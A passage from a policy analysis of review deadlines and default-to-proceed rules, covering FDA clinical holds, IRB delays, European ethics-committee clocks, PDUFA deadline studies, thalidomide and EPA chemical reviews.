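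Neither complaint includes a count of late questions, and both come from people who hear mainly from disappointed sponsors. But Marks has come close to admitting the problem, saying that the centre's workload contributes to the number of holds. If overworked reviewers hold applications they would have cleared with two more weeks, the deadline is turning a short delay into a long one. The sponsor loses at least the time needed to write a formal response, plus up to 30 days for the reply.

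The letter cited another figure that seems to support the complaint. Between 2014 and 2021, requests to start trials rose by 43% and clinical holds by 66%. Holds per request therefore rose by only about 16%. That increase might reflect reviewers becoming more defensive, or just more gene therapies.

Other numbers in the debate are unreliable. The letter said the biologics centre accounted for 90% of all FDA holds. Pink Sheet, using the agency's own data, counted 115 holds there in calendar year 2022 and 380 at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022, which makes the biologics centre's share about 23%. The letter also attributed 40% of holds to cell and gene therapies, a figure that Marden and Cho repeat, but the share in the same agency data was around 14%. The story that Awesome Capital reposted gives a total of 747 holds for 2022, about 250 more than the two centres' figures combined. The sources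 may have counted different things, such as partial holds or several trials under one IND. Until someone reconciles the figures, they are not a sound basis for an argument about the trend.

The decline in gene therapy holds is more informative. The biologics centre imposed 147 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2018 and 70 in 2022, under the same 30-day rule. In *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, Tull, Boehmer and colleagues assessed an attempt to reduce holds further in 2023 and 2024, and Inside Health Policy reports that they judged it a success. They are current and former FDA officials, including the former head of the gene therapy office, so they were partly assessing their own work. Still, if a change in how staff handle applications can prevent holds, some earlier holds must have resulted more from process than from the danger of the drug.

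The FDA sometimes backs down when a sponsor resists. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on two of its investigational new drug applications (INDs), complaining that the agency had given no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. Few sponsors are likely to sue, because it is a drastic step for a company that will need the same reviewers' approval later.

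Most disputes probably end without a formal hold. A sponsor who ignores the FDA's advice on day 29 risks a hold on day 30, so it may prefer to delay the trial or withdraw the application and file again. No hold then appears in the statistics, and the sponsor has none to disclose to investors. The figures for plant-based drugs give some idea of what hold counts leave out. Only 69% of the applications for cancer and 58% of the others received a "safe to proceed" decision at 30 days. About a quarter of each group ended in a hold or a withdrawal, and the rest received other responses, including requests for information. The study does not separate holds from withdrawals, and plant extracts are unusually hard to standardise, so these percentages can't be applied to drugs in general.

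Those "safe to proceed" decisions also count against the prediction that explicit approvals would become rare. The FDA often tells sponsors that they may begin, and sponsors have good reason to want this in writing to show hospitals and investors.

None of these rates measures how many dangers the 30-day review missed. The closest evidence comes from trials that the FDA halted after they had begun. Companies announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, most often after a patient had died or suffered a serious reaction. By the end of the period studied, the FDA had lifted about 80% of them, after an average of 6.2 months. It most often asked for changes to the trial plan. Toxicity was the reason for 29 of the 39 holds on cancer trials that became public between 2016 and 2021. Companies tend to disclose the holds that could move their share price, so these cases are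 not typical. They do show that the FDA is willing to halt a trial it earlier allowed, which Carpenter and Grimmer had reason to doubt.

### Ethics committees without a deadline

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. Many members serve part-time, and a full review has to wait for a meeting. The board may approve a study, require changes or reject it, and nobody at the institution can overrule a rejection.

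The best-documented case of IRB delay involves an observational study rather than a drug trial. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes the process of seeking approval for the study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or two IRB members can approve a low-risk study without a meeting. Ten sites granted this, 31 required full review, one exempted the study from review and one rejected it as too risky.

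Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required any substantive or procedural change. Most of the other changes concerned the wording of the consent form. Two boards insisted on provisions that increased the risk to participants. The researchers spent roughly 4,680 hours of staff time on the approvals.

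Because the study was the same everywhere, its risks cannot explain why one board took 15 times as long as another. A default-to-proceed deadline of 30 or even 60 days would have forced nearly all of these boards to act much sooner. It might also have led some to reject the study, as one did without a deadline. The 286 days include time when the application was back with the researchers, which a deadline with clock stops would have excluded.

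The National Cancer Institute (2026) presented median times from protocol submission to trial opening for cancer trials in 2023, ranging from 80 days for nationally sponsored trials to 180 days for those that an institution sponsored itself. These times cover much more than ethics review, since a hospital also has to negotiate a contract, agree a budget and work out which treatments insurers will pay for. A deadline for the IRB would not speed up those steps, and where contracts take longest, it might not make the trial open any sooner.

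National trials may be faster partly because one board can review a study for every site. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner and colleagues, 2010) found that sites using the institute's central board completed their reviews about a month sooner than other sites. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health has required a single IRB for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and other federal agencies followed in 2020. This reform removes duplicate reviews but sets no deadline for the one that remains. A study like Green's would wait for one board instead of the slowest of 43, but that board could still be slow.

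The deadline alone can't explain the difference between the FDA's 30 days and the 286 days at the veterans' clinics, because the FDA and IRBs do different work. The FDA mainly assesses whether the drug and the dose are safe enough to test, while an IRB also has to consider how researchers will recruit people and what they will tell them. The FDA has full-time chemists, toxicologists and physicians. Its applicants are also usually better prepared, because an IND requires months of laboratory work and many sponsors meet with the agency before filing.

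Those meetings affect the comparison because they move part of the review to before the clock starts. Guthrie and Eshoo complained that the biologics centre increasingly answered sponsors' questions only in writing, which can leave a sponsor unsure what the agency wants. If a sponsor takes four months to find out what to file, a count of days from filing leaves out that delay.

IRBs that have to compete for clients, like the independent board that IFP consulted about the rare-disease study, can also be quick without a deadline. The FDA's record shows that a public agency can review more than a thousand risky proposals a year under a default-to-proceed deadline and let nine in ten begin within a month. It is unclear how much of that speed comes from the deadline and how much from money and expert staff.

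Requiring affirmative approval does not guarantee a careful review either. Ellen Roche died in a study that the Johns Hopkins IRB had approved. The IRB could wait as long as it liked, but it did not have the FDA's toxicologists. The researchers had not filed an IND for the chemical she inhaled, so the FDA had no chance to object. An IND might have led to a hold over the lack of safety data on inhaling the chemical.

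### Ethics committees with deadlines in Britain and the EU

European ethics committees are a closer comparison to IRBs because they ask similar questions, and their deadlines have been law for two decades. A 2001 EU directive gave an ethics committee 60 days to issue an opinion on a drug trial. The committee could stop the clock only once, to request more information. Gene therapy and some other novel treatments had longer limits.

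Much like US law, the directive let trials of ordinary drugs start without a reply from the drug regulator, but not without approval from an ethics committee, which judged whether the trial treated its subjects properly. A sponsor could begin once the committee had given a favourable opinion and the national regulator had raised no objection within its own time limit. Gene therapy trials also needed the regulator's written authorisation.

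Britain kept these limits after leaving the EU and replaced them on 28 April 2026. The regulator and the ethics committee now assess an application together and give their first response within 30 days. If they ask for more information, they have 10 days to decide after the sponsor replies. The trial still needs a favourable ethics opinion, so the committee has a shot clock but no default-to-proceed rule. Sponsors of some lower-risk trials can notify the regulator instead of going through a full assessment, but they still need ethics review.

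A legal limit on review does not make the whole process short. The British government reported in 2025 that commercial trials were taking more than 250 days to set up and promised to cut this to 150 by March 2026. The 60-day limit on ethics review had been in force throughout. As at the American cancer centres, much of the time outside review goes on contracts, costing and finding staff at each hospital. Even so, the limit may well have prevented reviews like the 798-day one at the veterans' clinic.

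The EU's newer Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, comes closest to tacit approval. One country leads the assessment of the drug and the overall trial design, while every country involved examines matters such as consent and the suitability of its own hospitals. The completeness check normally takes up to 10 days, the assessment up to 45 and the countries' decisions up to 5, for a total of up to 60. Corrections and questions can extend this to 106 days, and some advanced therapies can take longer.

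Silence has three different effects along the way:

- If the lead country does not say in time whether the application is complete, the application counts as complete.
- If the sponsor does not answer a question in time, the application lapses in every country.
- If a country does not announce its decision within the final five days, the lead country's conclusion on the drug and the trial design becomes its decision.

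The third rule avoids the main complaint against tacit approval, that a permit can be issued without anyone having considered the public interest. Before the rule applies, the lead country has already assessed the science and written down its conclusion. A country that doesn't respond loses only its chance to disagree. But the rule doesn't help a sponsor if the lead country never finishes its assessment, because there is no conclusion to adopt. It also gives little protection if a country fails to examine consent or local hospitals, because the lead country's report doesn't cover them. A country must still refuse a trial if its ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is binding nationwide under its law.

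The second rule addresses stalled applications, a problem that American law leaves largely unresolved. A sponsor may take as long as it likes to answer an FDA hold, and the agency may declare the application inactive only after the hold has lasted a year. The European rule clears stalled applications from the queue, but a sponsor who needs a new animal study must withdraw and start again.

### A proposal to drop the wait for early trials

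Some American reformers now want to remove the FDA's 30-day wait from part of early research. In June 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, proposed a notification pathway for phase 1 trials. It also recommended clearer communication about "safe-to-proceed" decisions and holds, and a clearer distinction between the data an IND must contain and the data sponsors only presume are required. In August the foundation issued a table that added better practice in pre-IND meetings and IND review to these recommendations.

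Under Australia's long-standing notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the application before the trial starts. The scheme saves the regulator time and is popular with companies that want early results, but it works only if the ethics committee can judge the toxicology or find someone who can.

A similar American pathway would leave the IRB as the main check before the first volunteer receives the drug. Trials that now wait for both the FDA and the IRB would wait only for the IRB, which has no deadline, and a sponsor whose IRB takes three months would gain nothing from skipping the FDA's 30-day review. IRBs would also have to look for the missing certificates and weak stopping rules that now lead to FDA holds. Well-funded sponsors could hire an independent board with the right experts, but academic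 researchers would have to rely on their university's board, whatever its expertise.

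## Statistical studies of drug-approval deadlines

After a company finishes its trials, it needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug. Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, the agency has worked to target dates for these decisions. Most researchers call the dates deadlines, but they are performance goals, and a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. Studies of PDUFA therefore don't show what happens when work can proceed if a reviewer doesn't respond in time. They are still the best statistical evidence on how a fixed date changes a reviewer's decisions, because both the date of each approval and the drug's later safety problems are on record.

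### Fees in exchange for target dates

Before 1992 taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews, and the FDA had no effective time limit. Under PDUFA, companies pay a fee with each application. The fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to nearly $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. The fees pay for reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to act on 90% of applications within a set number of months. The agency negotiates these targets with the industry every five years. The letter recording their agreement also defines when each clock starts, according to the think tank American Action Forum.

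The FDA's current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, sets targets for reviewing a drug with a new active ingredient: ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review. Priority review is for drugs that treat serious conditions or clearly improve on existing treatments. Both clocks start after a 60-day check that the application is fit to review, so the company should have an answer about 12 months after applying, or 8 for a priority review.

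The FDA can meet its goal either by approving the application or by sending a "complete response letter", which refuses the application for now and lists what is wrong with it. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new clock.

No law requires the FDA to meet its drug-approval deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out in 2008. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the pressure is financial, because poor performance could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. It also notes that the agency has less reason to hurry once a drug is late, because that drug can no longer count towards the year's goal.

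The FDA keeps to its dates far better than most agencies with statutory deadlines. According to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the year to September 2024. It also met 25 of 32 procedural goals, which cover tasks such as holding meetings on time. For the following year's applications, it could still meet at most eight of the ten review goals. The goals do not cover reviews of new applications to test drugs in humans (INDs) or the monitoring of drugs already on sale, so monitoring could lose staff to work that has a target date.

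The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, and the agency's *PDUFA VIII* page notes that renewal requires new legislation. In August 2026 the agency published a proposed letter for 2028 to 2032. The letter keeps the existing review timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology trade group BIO. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a new type of extension. If inspectors find problems at a factory and the company meets the FDA to discuss its corrections, the agency may extend the goal date once, by three months. An outside contractor would also study why the agency misses and extends goal dates. According to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior FDA official does not expect the November 2026 elections to affect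 the renewal.

### Deadlines and staff arrived together

Reviews became much faster after 1992, though the published figures are not all comparable. KFF Health News reports that reviews averaged 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. This exaggerates the improvement, because a few very slow reviews raise an average but barely affect a median. The article for emergency physicians reports that the median fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of PDUFA.

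It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers would have shortened the queue even without deadlines. The mix of drugs also changed. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992. This would have lowered the average review time even if neither priority nor standard reviews had become faster.

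Ernst Berndt and co-authors (2005) found that approval times were already falling before PDUFA and fell faster after it passed. Their estimate of PDUFA's effect includes the effects of everything that changed in 1992, such as the new staff. In 2003, Carpenter and a different group of co-authors had found that reviews became shorter as the number of reviewers grew, whether fees or taxes funded the reviewers. A legislature that copied PDUFA's deadlines without its funding should therefore expect a smaller gain in speed.

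Philipson, Berndt and co-authors (2008) compared the benefits of the faster reviews with their risks. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved up to 310,000 life-years. They used the drugs that companies had submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons to calculate an extreme upper bound on the losses, about 56,000 life-years. Even their lowest estimate of the benefit was more than double this figure.

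That is a strong result in favour of speed, but the upper bound leaves out harm from drugs that stay on the market. A hurried reviewer may approve a drug that deserves approval but at too high a dose, or with a label that omits a dangerous interaction, and the drug can then injure people for years. The estimate also covers PDUFA as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the same fees without deadlines would have done better.

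### Approvals bunch before the date

The deadlines' effect on timing is easier to isolate. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. They controlled for the size of the drug centre's staff and the largest companies.

Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month 6 as in month 4, and 12 times as likely as in month 8. Before PDUFA, approval was less likely in month 6 than in the months around it. Standard drugs first had a 12-month deadline, and approvals peaked in month 12. When the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, the peak moved to month 10.

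Extra staff could make every month of a review more productive, but they would not produce a peak that moves with the deadline. Carpenter and Grimmer's model of a bonus for on-time approval predicts such a peak.

The model also predicts that approvals stop for a while after the deadline, but the data fit this prediction less closely. Priority approvals remained common in month 7. Under the ten-month deadline, approval was about twice as likely in month 10 as in month 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Approvals also had smaller peaks three months after the deadline, in month 9 for priority drugs and month 13 for standard ones. The FDA can add three months to a review if the company submits a major amendment, so these drugs were probably approved on time for their revised deadlines.

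### Safety problems after approval

The bunching of approvals just before deadlines would be harmless if the deadlines only made the FDA act sooner on reviews it had already finished. To test this, researchers have compared the later safety records of drugs approved just before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times. They mostly count safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label.

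Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first such study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had several times the odds of a later withdrawal or boxed warning. Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion.

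In a fuller study in 2012, Carpenter and colleagues looked at 337 new drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, again comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. Their model adjusted for the disease, the number of drugs already available to treat it, the year, priority status and the company's experience with the FDA. The odds of a safety withdrawal were almost seven times as high for the near-deadline drugs. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, this odds ratio would imply that about 12% of the near-deadline drugs were. The odds of a new boxed warning were more than three times as high for the near-deadline drugs.

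They also found about 70% more safety alerts for near-deadline drugs. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue particular dosage forms of these drugs, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff complained that they had too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under PDUFA were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If the last-minute rush were the cause, committee reviews should be especially rare among drugs approved near the deadline, but the study found a significant difference in only one of its two models.

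Later replications reached different results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety communications together. Drugs approved near the deadline had almost twice the rate of these events. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings...* (Schick, Miller et al., 2017) used the FDA's internal database to study 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. It found no link between the timing of approval and either withdrawals or boxed warnings.

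| Study | Drugs | Outcome | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, as first published | Approved under PDUFA | Safety withdrawal | 5.5 times the odds | 1.3–27.8 |
| | | Boxed warning | 4.4 times the odds | 1.2–20.5 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5–32 |
| | | Boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2–8.7 |
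| Downing's team | 222 | Any of three safety events | 1.9 times the rate | 1.2–3.1 |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | Withdrawal or boxed warning | No significant link | – |

The intervals for the 2012 study are calculated from its published standard errors. They are very wide because withdrawals are rare. The data are consistent with near-deadline drugs having anywhere from 1.5 to 32 times the odds of withdrawal, and a policymaker would react very differently to those two numbers.

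Small numbers also weaken the negative result from Schick and colleagues, because only 11 of the 219 drugs they studied were withdrawn. If half of the drugs had been approved near the deadline and accounted for nine of the 11 withdrawals, their odds of withdrawal would be nearly five times those of the other drugs, but the difference would still narrowly fail a standard exact test of significance. The 30 boxed warnings in the study are better evidence against a large effect, but a modest effect could easily go undetected with so few.

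Both sides also had a stake in the dispute. Schick's co-authors included Nardinelli and Lanthier, who had disputed the 2008 study, and all of them worked for the agency whose decisions they were assessing. Carpenter had published a theory that predicted the result. Downing's team was not involved in the dispute, and their smaller, more precise estimate seems the best guide to the size of the association.

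### Would these drugs have caused trouble anyway?

An association of this size could arise without any rushing, because simple applications may clear early while difficult ones take all the time available. Suppose 100 simple drugs are approved well before the deadline, and 4 of them later need a warning. Another 100 are harder to assess and take until the deadline, and 12 of those need a warning. Another 20, the hardest, go past the deadline, and 4 of those need one. Even though no review was rushed, 12% of the near-deadline drugs need a warning, compared with 8 of the other 120, or about 7%. The near-deadline rate is 1.8 times as high, roughly what Downing's team found.

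Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, and the result held. But they could match only on characteristics in the data, such as priority status, so they might have missed something a reviewer noticed in the file, such as a puzzling liver result in a few patients.

They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken equally long before PDUFA, when no deadline applied. If drugs that take 11 or 12 months are just harder to review, the earlier ones should have had as many problems, but they had fewer. This test is better but still imperfect. When reviews averaged more than two years, a drug approved within 12 months was among the fastest and probably among the easiest, whereas under PDUFA it was an ordinary case.

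The evidence on whether faster reviews lead to more safety problems is contradictory, so speed in itself may not be the problem. Mary Olson (2008) found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. Downing's team found that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. The results may differ partly because Olson counted reports from doctors, patients and companies, while Downing's team counted actions by the FDA. If reviews of under 200 days are safe, a plausible reason is that they end early because the evidence is clear, whereas a review that ends on the deadline may have ended because time ran out.

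Safety labels are an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of serious psychiatric reactions. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* recounts that later trials and studies did not confirm the danger, and the FDA removed the warning. A study that counts boxed warnings would record varenicline as a bad approval. Such counts can also miss harm from drugs that few people take, because there are too few reports to reveal it.

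The FDA may have been right to approve a drug that later receives a boxed warning. According to *US postmarketed drug removals*, a withdrawal reflects a judgement that the risk cannot be managed well enough for the approved use, while a boxed warning lets doctors keep prescribing the drug with the risk in mind. Doctors also accept more risk in drugs for serious illnesses. Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning and, according to RAPS, noted that more inherent risk is medically acceptable in such drugs.

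They found that trial size did not predict later safety problems either, and argued that these problems may be undetectable before approval with the data reviewers now have. If so, a longer review of the same file would not have found them, and a deadline would make little difference. This seems too strong as a general claim, because some near-deadline harm may come from poor labels and not from undiscovered dangers. But a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will usually not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, however long the FDA studies the results.

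### The December surge

Reviewers also hurry when no formal deadline is near. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 onwards. About 19% of all approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. In the US, the last ten days of a month had about 45% more approvals than either of the earlier ten-day periods.

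No country in the study judged its regulator on approvals per calendar year. The US reporting year ends in September, so an official who wanted good annual figures would hurry in September rather than December. Approvals also rose in the US in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year, but not the other way round. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

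Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved in other months, in both US and European data. The gap was wider in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. The December drugs were no more chemically novel than the others, and the US gap remained after adjustment for how widely each drug was used.

Companies might have timed risky applications so that the review would end in December, when scrutiny was lax. To test this, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each US drug was due for a decision, and found that drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others. This indicates that companies did not time their applications this way, but it is also a bigger problem than the researchers suggest for the theory that lax December reviews cause harm. If the theory were right, drugs due in December should turn out somewhat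 worse, since more of them would go through a lax review. The test is weak because the FDA approves many drugs well before or after the due date. Still, it leaves open the possibility that drugs approved in December differ in some way the data do not capture.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year in the US and EU and about 1,200 reported adverse effects per drug. A 20% increase would add roughly 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of reports involve a death. The calculation assumes the drug caused each of those deaths, but a report shows only that somebody suspected it did. The researchers say they can't tell whether the December surge in approvals does harm on balance. If regulators are too cautious for the rest of the year, laxer reviews in December might be closer to the right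 standard, and patients would gain from getting drugs sooner.

The study changes the baseline for judging deadlines, because reviewers without a formal deadline still hurry at times, prompted by dates unrelated to when the file arrived. A rule that counts 30 days from each filing spreads deadlines over the year as widely as the applications, whereas a board that has to clear everything by the end of each quarter faces all its deadlines at once. Cohen and colleagues suggest either capping approvals in any one month or re-examining, in early January, drugs approved in the December rush.

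### Where silence would have meant yes

None of the ratios in these studies can be transferred to a default-to-proceed deadline. A drug approved near its deadline had been through months of review by paid specialists, but a research plan that proceeds because its deadline passed may not have been reviewed at all. The PDUFA studies might therefore understate the danger of an overloaded board.

Studies of drug-approval deadlines might also overstate the risk of deadlines in research review, because a board under a default-to-proceed rule earns no credit for approving on time. Its typical mistake might instead be refusing a sound plan, which would never appear in a study of safety withdrawals.

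PDUFA's deadlines do not seem to have made the FDA refuse more applications. By the emergency physicians' account, the share of drugs it eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, though the new fee may account for part of the rise by discouraging weak applications. Of the applications from fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round, and the rest needed another round or failed. The Chamber of Commerce complains that the agency sends too many complete response letters to applications that it eventually approves, often over problems at a factory. Carpenter and colleagues left unapproved drugs out of their sample, partly because a refusal before the deadline returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation.

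The timing result is the most likely to apply to research review. FDA reviewers moved their decisions to a date that had no legal force, and moved them again when the date changed. A research board with a 30-day clock will probably make many of its decisions in the last few days, and any work it leaves until then will suffer. At the FDA, that work was writing the label and getting outside advice. For a board reviewing a risky experiment, it would probably be setting conditions, such as who monitors the experiment and what would make the team stop. The board could protect this work by setting an earlier internal date for it, much as the FDA's biologics centre does for clinical holds.

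The board would also find it much harder than drug regulators do to learn whether its deadline was too short. Millions of people take approved drugs, and doctors in many countries report problems. Even with these reports and more than a decade of follow-up, researchers still disagree about whether drugs approved near the deadline are more dangerous. A board that reviews 100 plans a year would have only a handful of incidents to learn from.

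## Before and after: reviews whose default outcome was changed

The FDA's goal dates changed when it made decisions, but not what happened to a drug if the agency stayed silent. Three other reforms changed that default outcome. In 1962 the US Congress ended a default-to-proceed rule for new drugs, and in 2016 it ended another for new chemicals. In 2018 China introduced one for drug trials. Each reform also changed the reviewers' staff, standards or workload, so the effect of the default itself is hard to isolate.

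### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug could go on the market. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, no formal rules governed the data the company had to submit.

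In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative already available in dozens of countries. The FDA had only a handful of medical officers, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* explains, and supervisors gave the file to the newest, Kelsey, who had reviewed one application before. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that they thought it "a very easy one", since nobody expected trouble from sleeping pills.

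A chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the application with Kelsey, and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that all three found faults. The chemist found mistakes in the translations of the German documents. The pharmacologist doubted that the animal studies showed much about people, because animals absorb thalidomide poorly. Kelsey thought the clinical studies were too incomplete to support the company's claims. So the team had good reason to think the evidence of safety was thin, but it had no evidence yet that the drug had hurt anyone.

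The FDA could formally refuse the application, which meant offering Merrell a hearing, or do nothing, which meant letting the drug go on sale. In Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Jennifer Vanderbes recounts how Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer, told Kelsey she could instead call the application incomplete. On 10 November 1960, with the 60 days almost over, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the animal and human studies were incomplete, that the company had not looked at long-term safety and that parts of the file were inconsistent or confusing. The letter gave the FDA another 60 days without approving or refusing the drug.

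Merrell had five tons of thalidomide ready to sell in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018), and pressed the agency hard. Kelsey kept asking for evidence, which restarted the clock several times, according to the historian John Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Meanwhile, she searched the medical literature and learned of serious side effects among European users, which gave her grounds for further delay. In November 1961, a year after her first letter, the German maker withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with them. Merrell gave up its US application the following March.

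The 60-day default came close to putting thalidomide on sale in the United States. If the file had gone to an overworked reviewer, the drug could have reached pharmacies in November 1960 without anyone at the FDA approving it. Requiring affirmative approval would have prevented that, but it would not have stopped a reviewer who shared the supervisors' opinion of sleeping pills from approving the drug.

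But the default hardly constrained a reviewer who wanted more time. The FDA decided what counted as a complete application, and a letter was enough to restart the clock, so Kelsey could make a default-to-proceed rule work almost like one that required affirmative approval. She needed to be able to restart the clock repeatedly because, although her doubts in November 1960 were sound, the decisive evidence came a year later. The mobile-phone tower rule allows only a single list of missing items. Under that rule, she could not have added the side effects she discovered after her first letter and would have had to attempt a formal refusal. A limit on clock restarts therefore needs an exception for newly discovered dangers.

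As in Carpenter's stopping model, waiting helped because information kept arriving, in this case from countries where patients were already taking the drug. A board that delays an experiment nobody else is running would learn much less in a year.

Warsh, drawing on Carpenter's history of the FDA, points out that Kelsey belonged to a team that was applying new professional standards, so stopping the drug did not depend only on her stubbornness, though popular accounts often present her as a lone heroine. The FDA reviewed drugs before sale but not before testing, so neither kind of default could have protected Americans who took thalidomide in trials. Merrell had already distributed the drug to American doctors for these trials, and *Keeping Watch*, in University of Chicago Magazine, describes how Kelsey and her colleagues had to track down the doses after the German withdrawal.

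### What the 1962 law changed

The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress had been debating changes to drug law for years, and by October it had passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to the table of reforms in *The Woman Who Said No 50 Times* (2026), a drug now needed the FDA's approval, and the agency's silence no longer counted as approval. The amendments also made companies prove that their drugs worked, obtain patients' consent to trials and submit trial plans in advance. Today's IND, with its 30-day clock, grew out of that last requirement.

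Drug reviews later became much longer. The requirement to prove effectiveness explains this at least as well as the loss of the deadline does, because it meant larger trials and far more data to check. Kelsey's letters also show that the old deadline had not forced the FDA to decide within 60 days. The new default probably made the most difference to applications that nobody had got round to reading, because after 1962 a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had neglected its file.

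### New chemicals before and after 2016

The EPA's review of new chemicals is a closer comparison because Congress changed the default but kept the deadline. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA had not acted within 90 days, or 180 with an extension. Since Congress amended the act in June 2016, companies have had to wait for the EPA to make a formal finding on the chemical's risk.

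The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reviews that the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022 and found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. National Law Review reports that the EPA completed 1,163 reviews and that between 53% and 90% of them took 181 days or more. The range presumably reflects differences between years.

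In early 2026, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had been waiting more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. The council credited the EPA with modest progress, but its count of cases past 90 days had not changed since 23 January, and its count of cases older than a year had risen by about 1%.

Comparing these times with those from before 2016 would be misleading. Under the old law, a review could end on day 90 without a conclusion, letting the chemical through. An unfinished review now stays open and counts towards the backlog. The old rule would have let roughly 1,000 of the 1,163 chemicals through before the EPA finished reviewing them, unless the agency had worked faster than it did, issued orders to block them or persuaded the companies to wait.

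The new default also gave EPA reviewers more work. They could once let chemicals that looked harmless pass without comment, but now they must write a finding on those too. GAO found in 2023 that the agency had struggled to recruit and develop the staff it needed, and the official in charge of the office expected the difficulties to continue even though the new-chemicals programme had priority for resources.

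Another part of the 2016 law helps separate the effect of the default from the effect of the staff shortage. It set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already in use, which stay on the market during the review. For the first ten, the EPA finished the opening step on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines, even though a late review neither releases a new chemical nor holds one back. This suggests that much of the delay for new chemicals came from a lack of capacity and would have occurred under either default. Under the old default, though, the delay would have let unreviewed chemicals onto the market.

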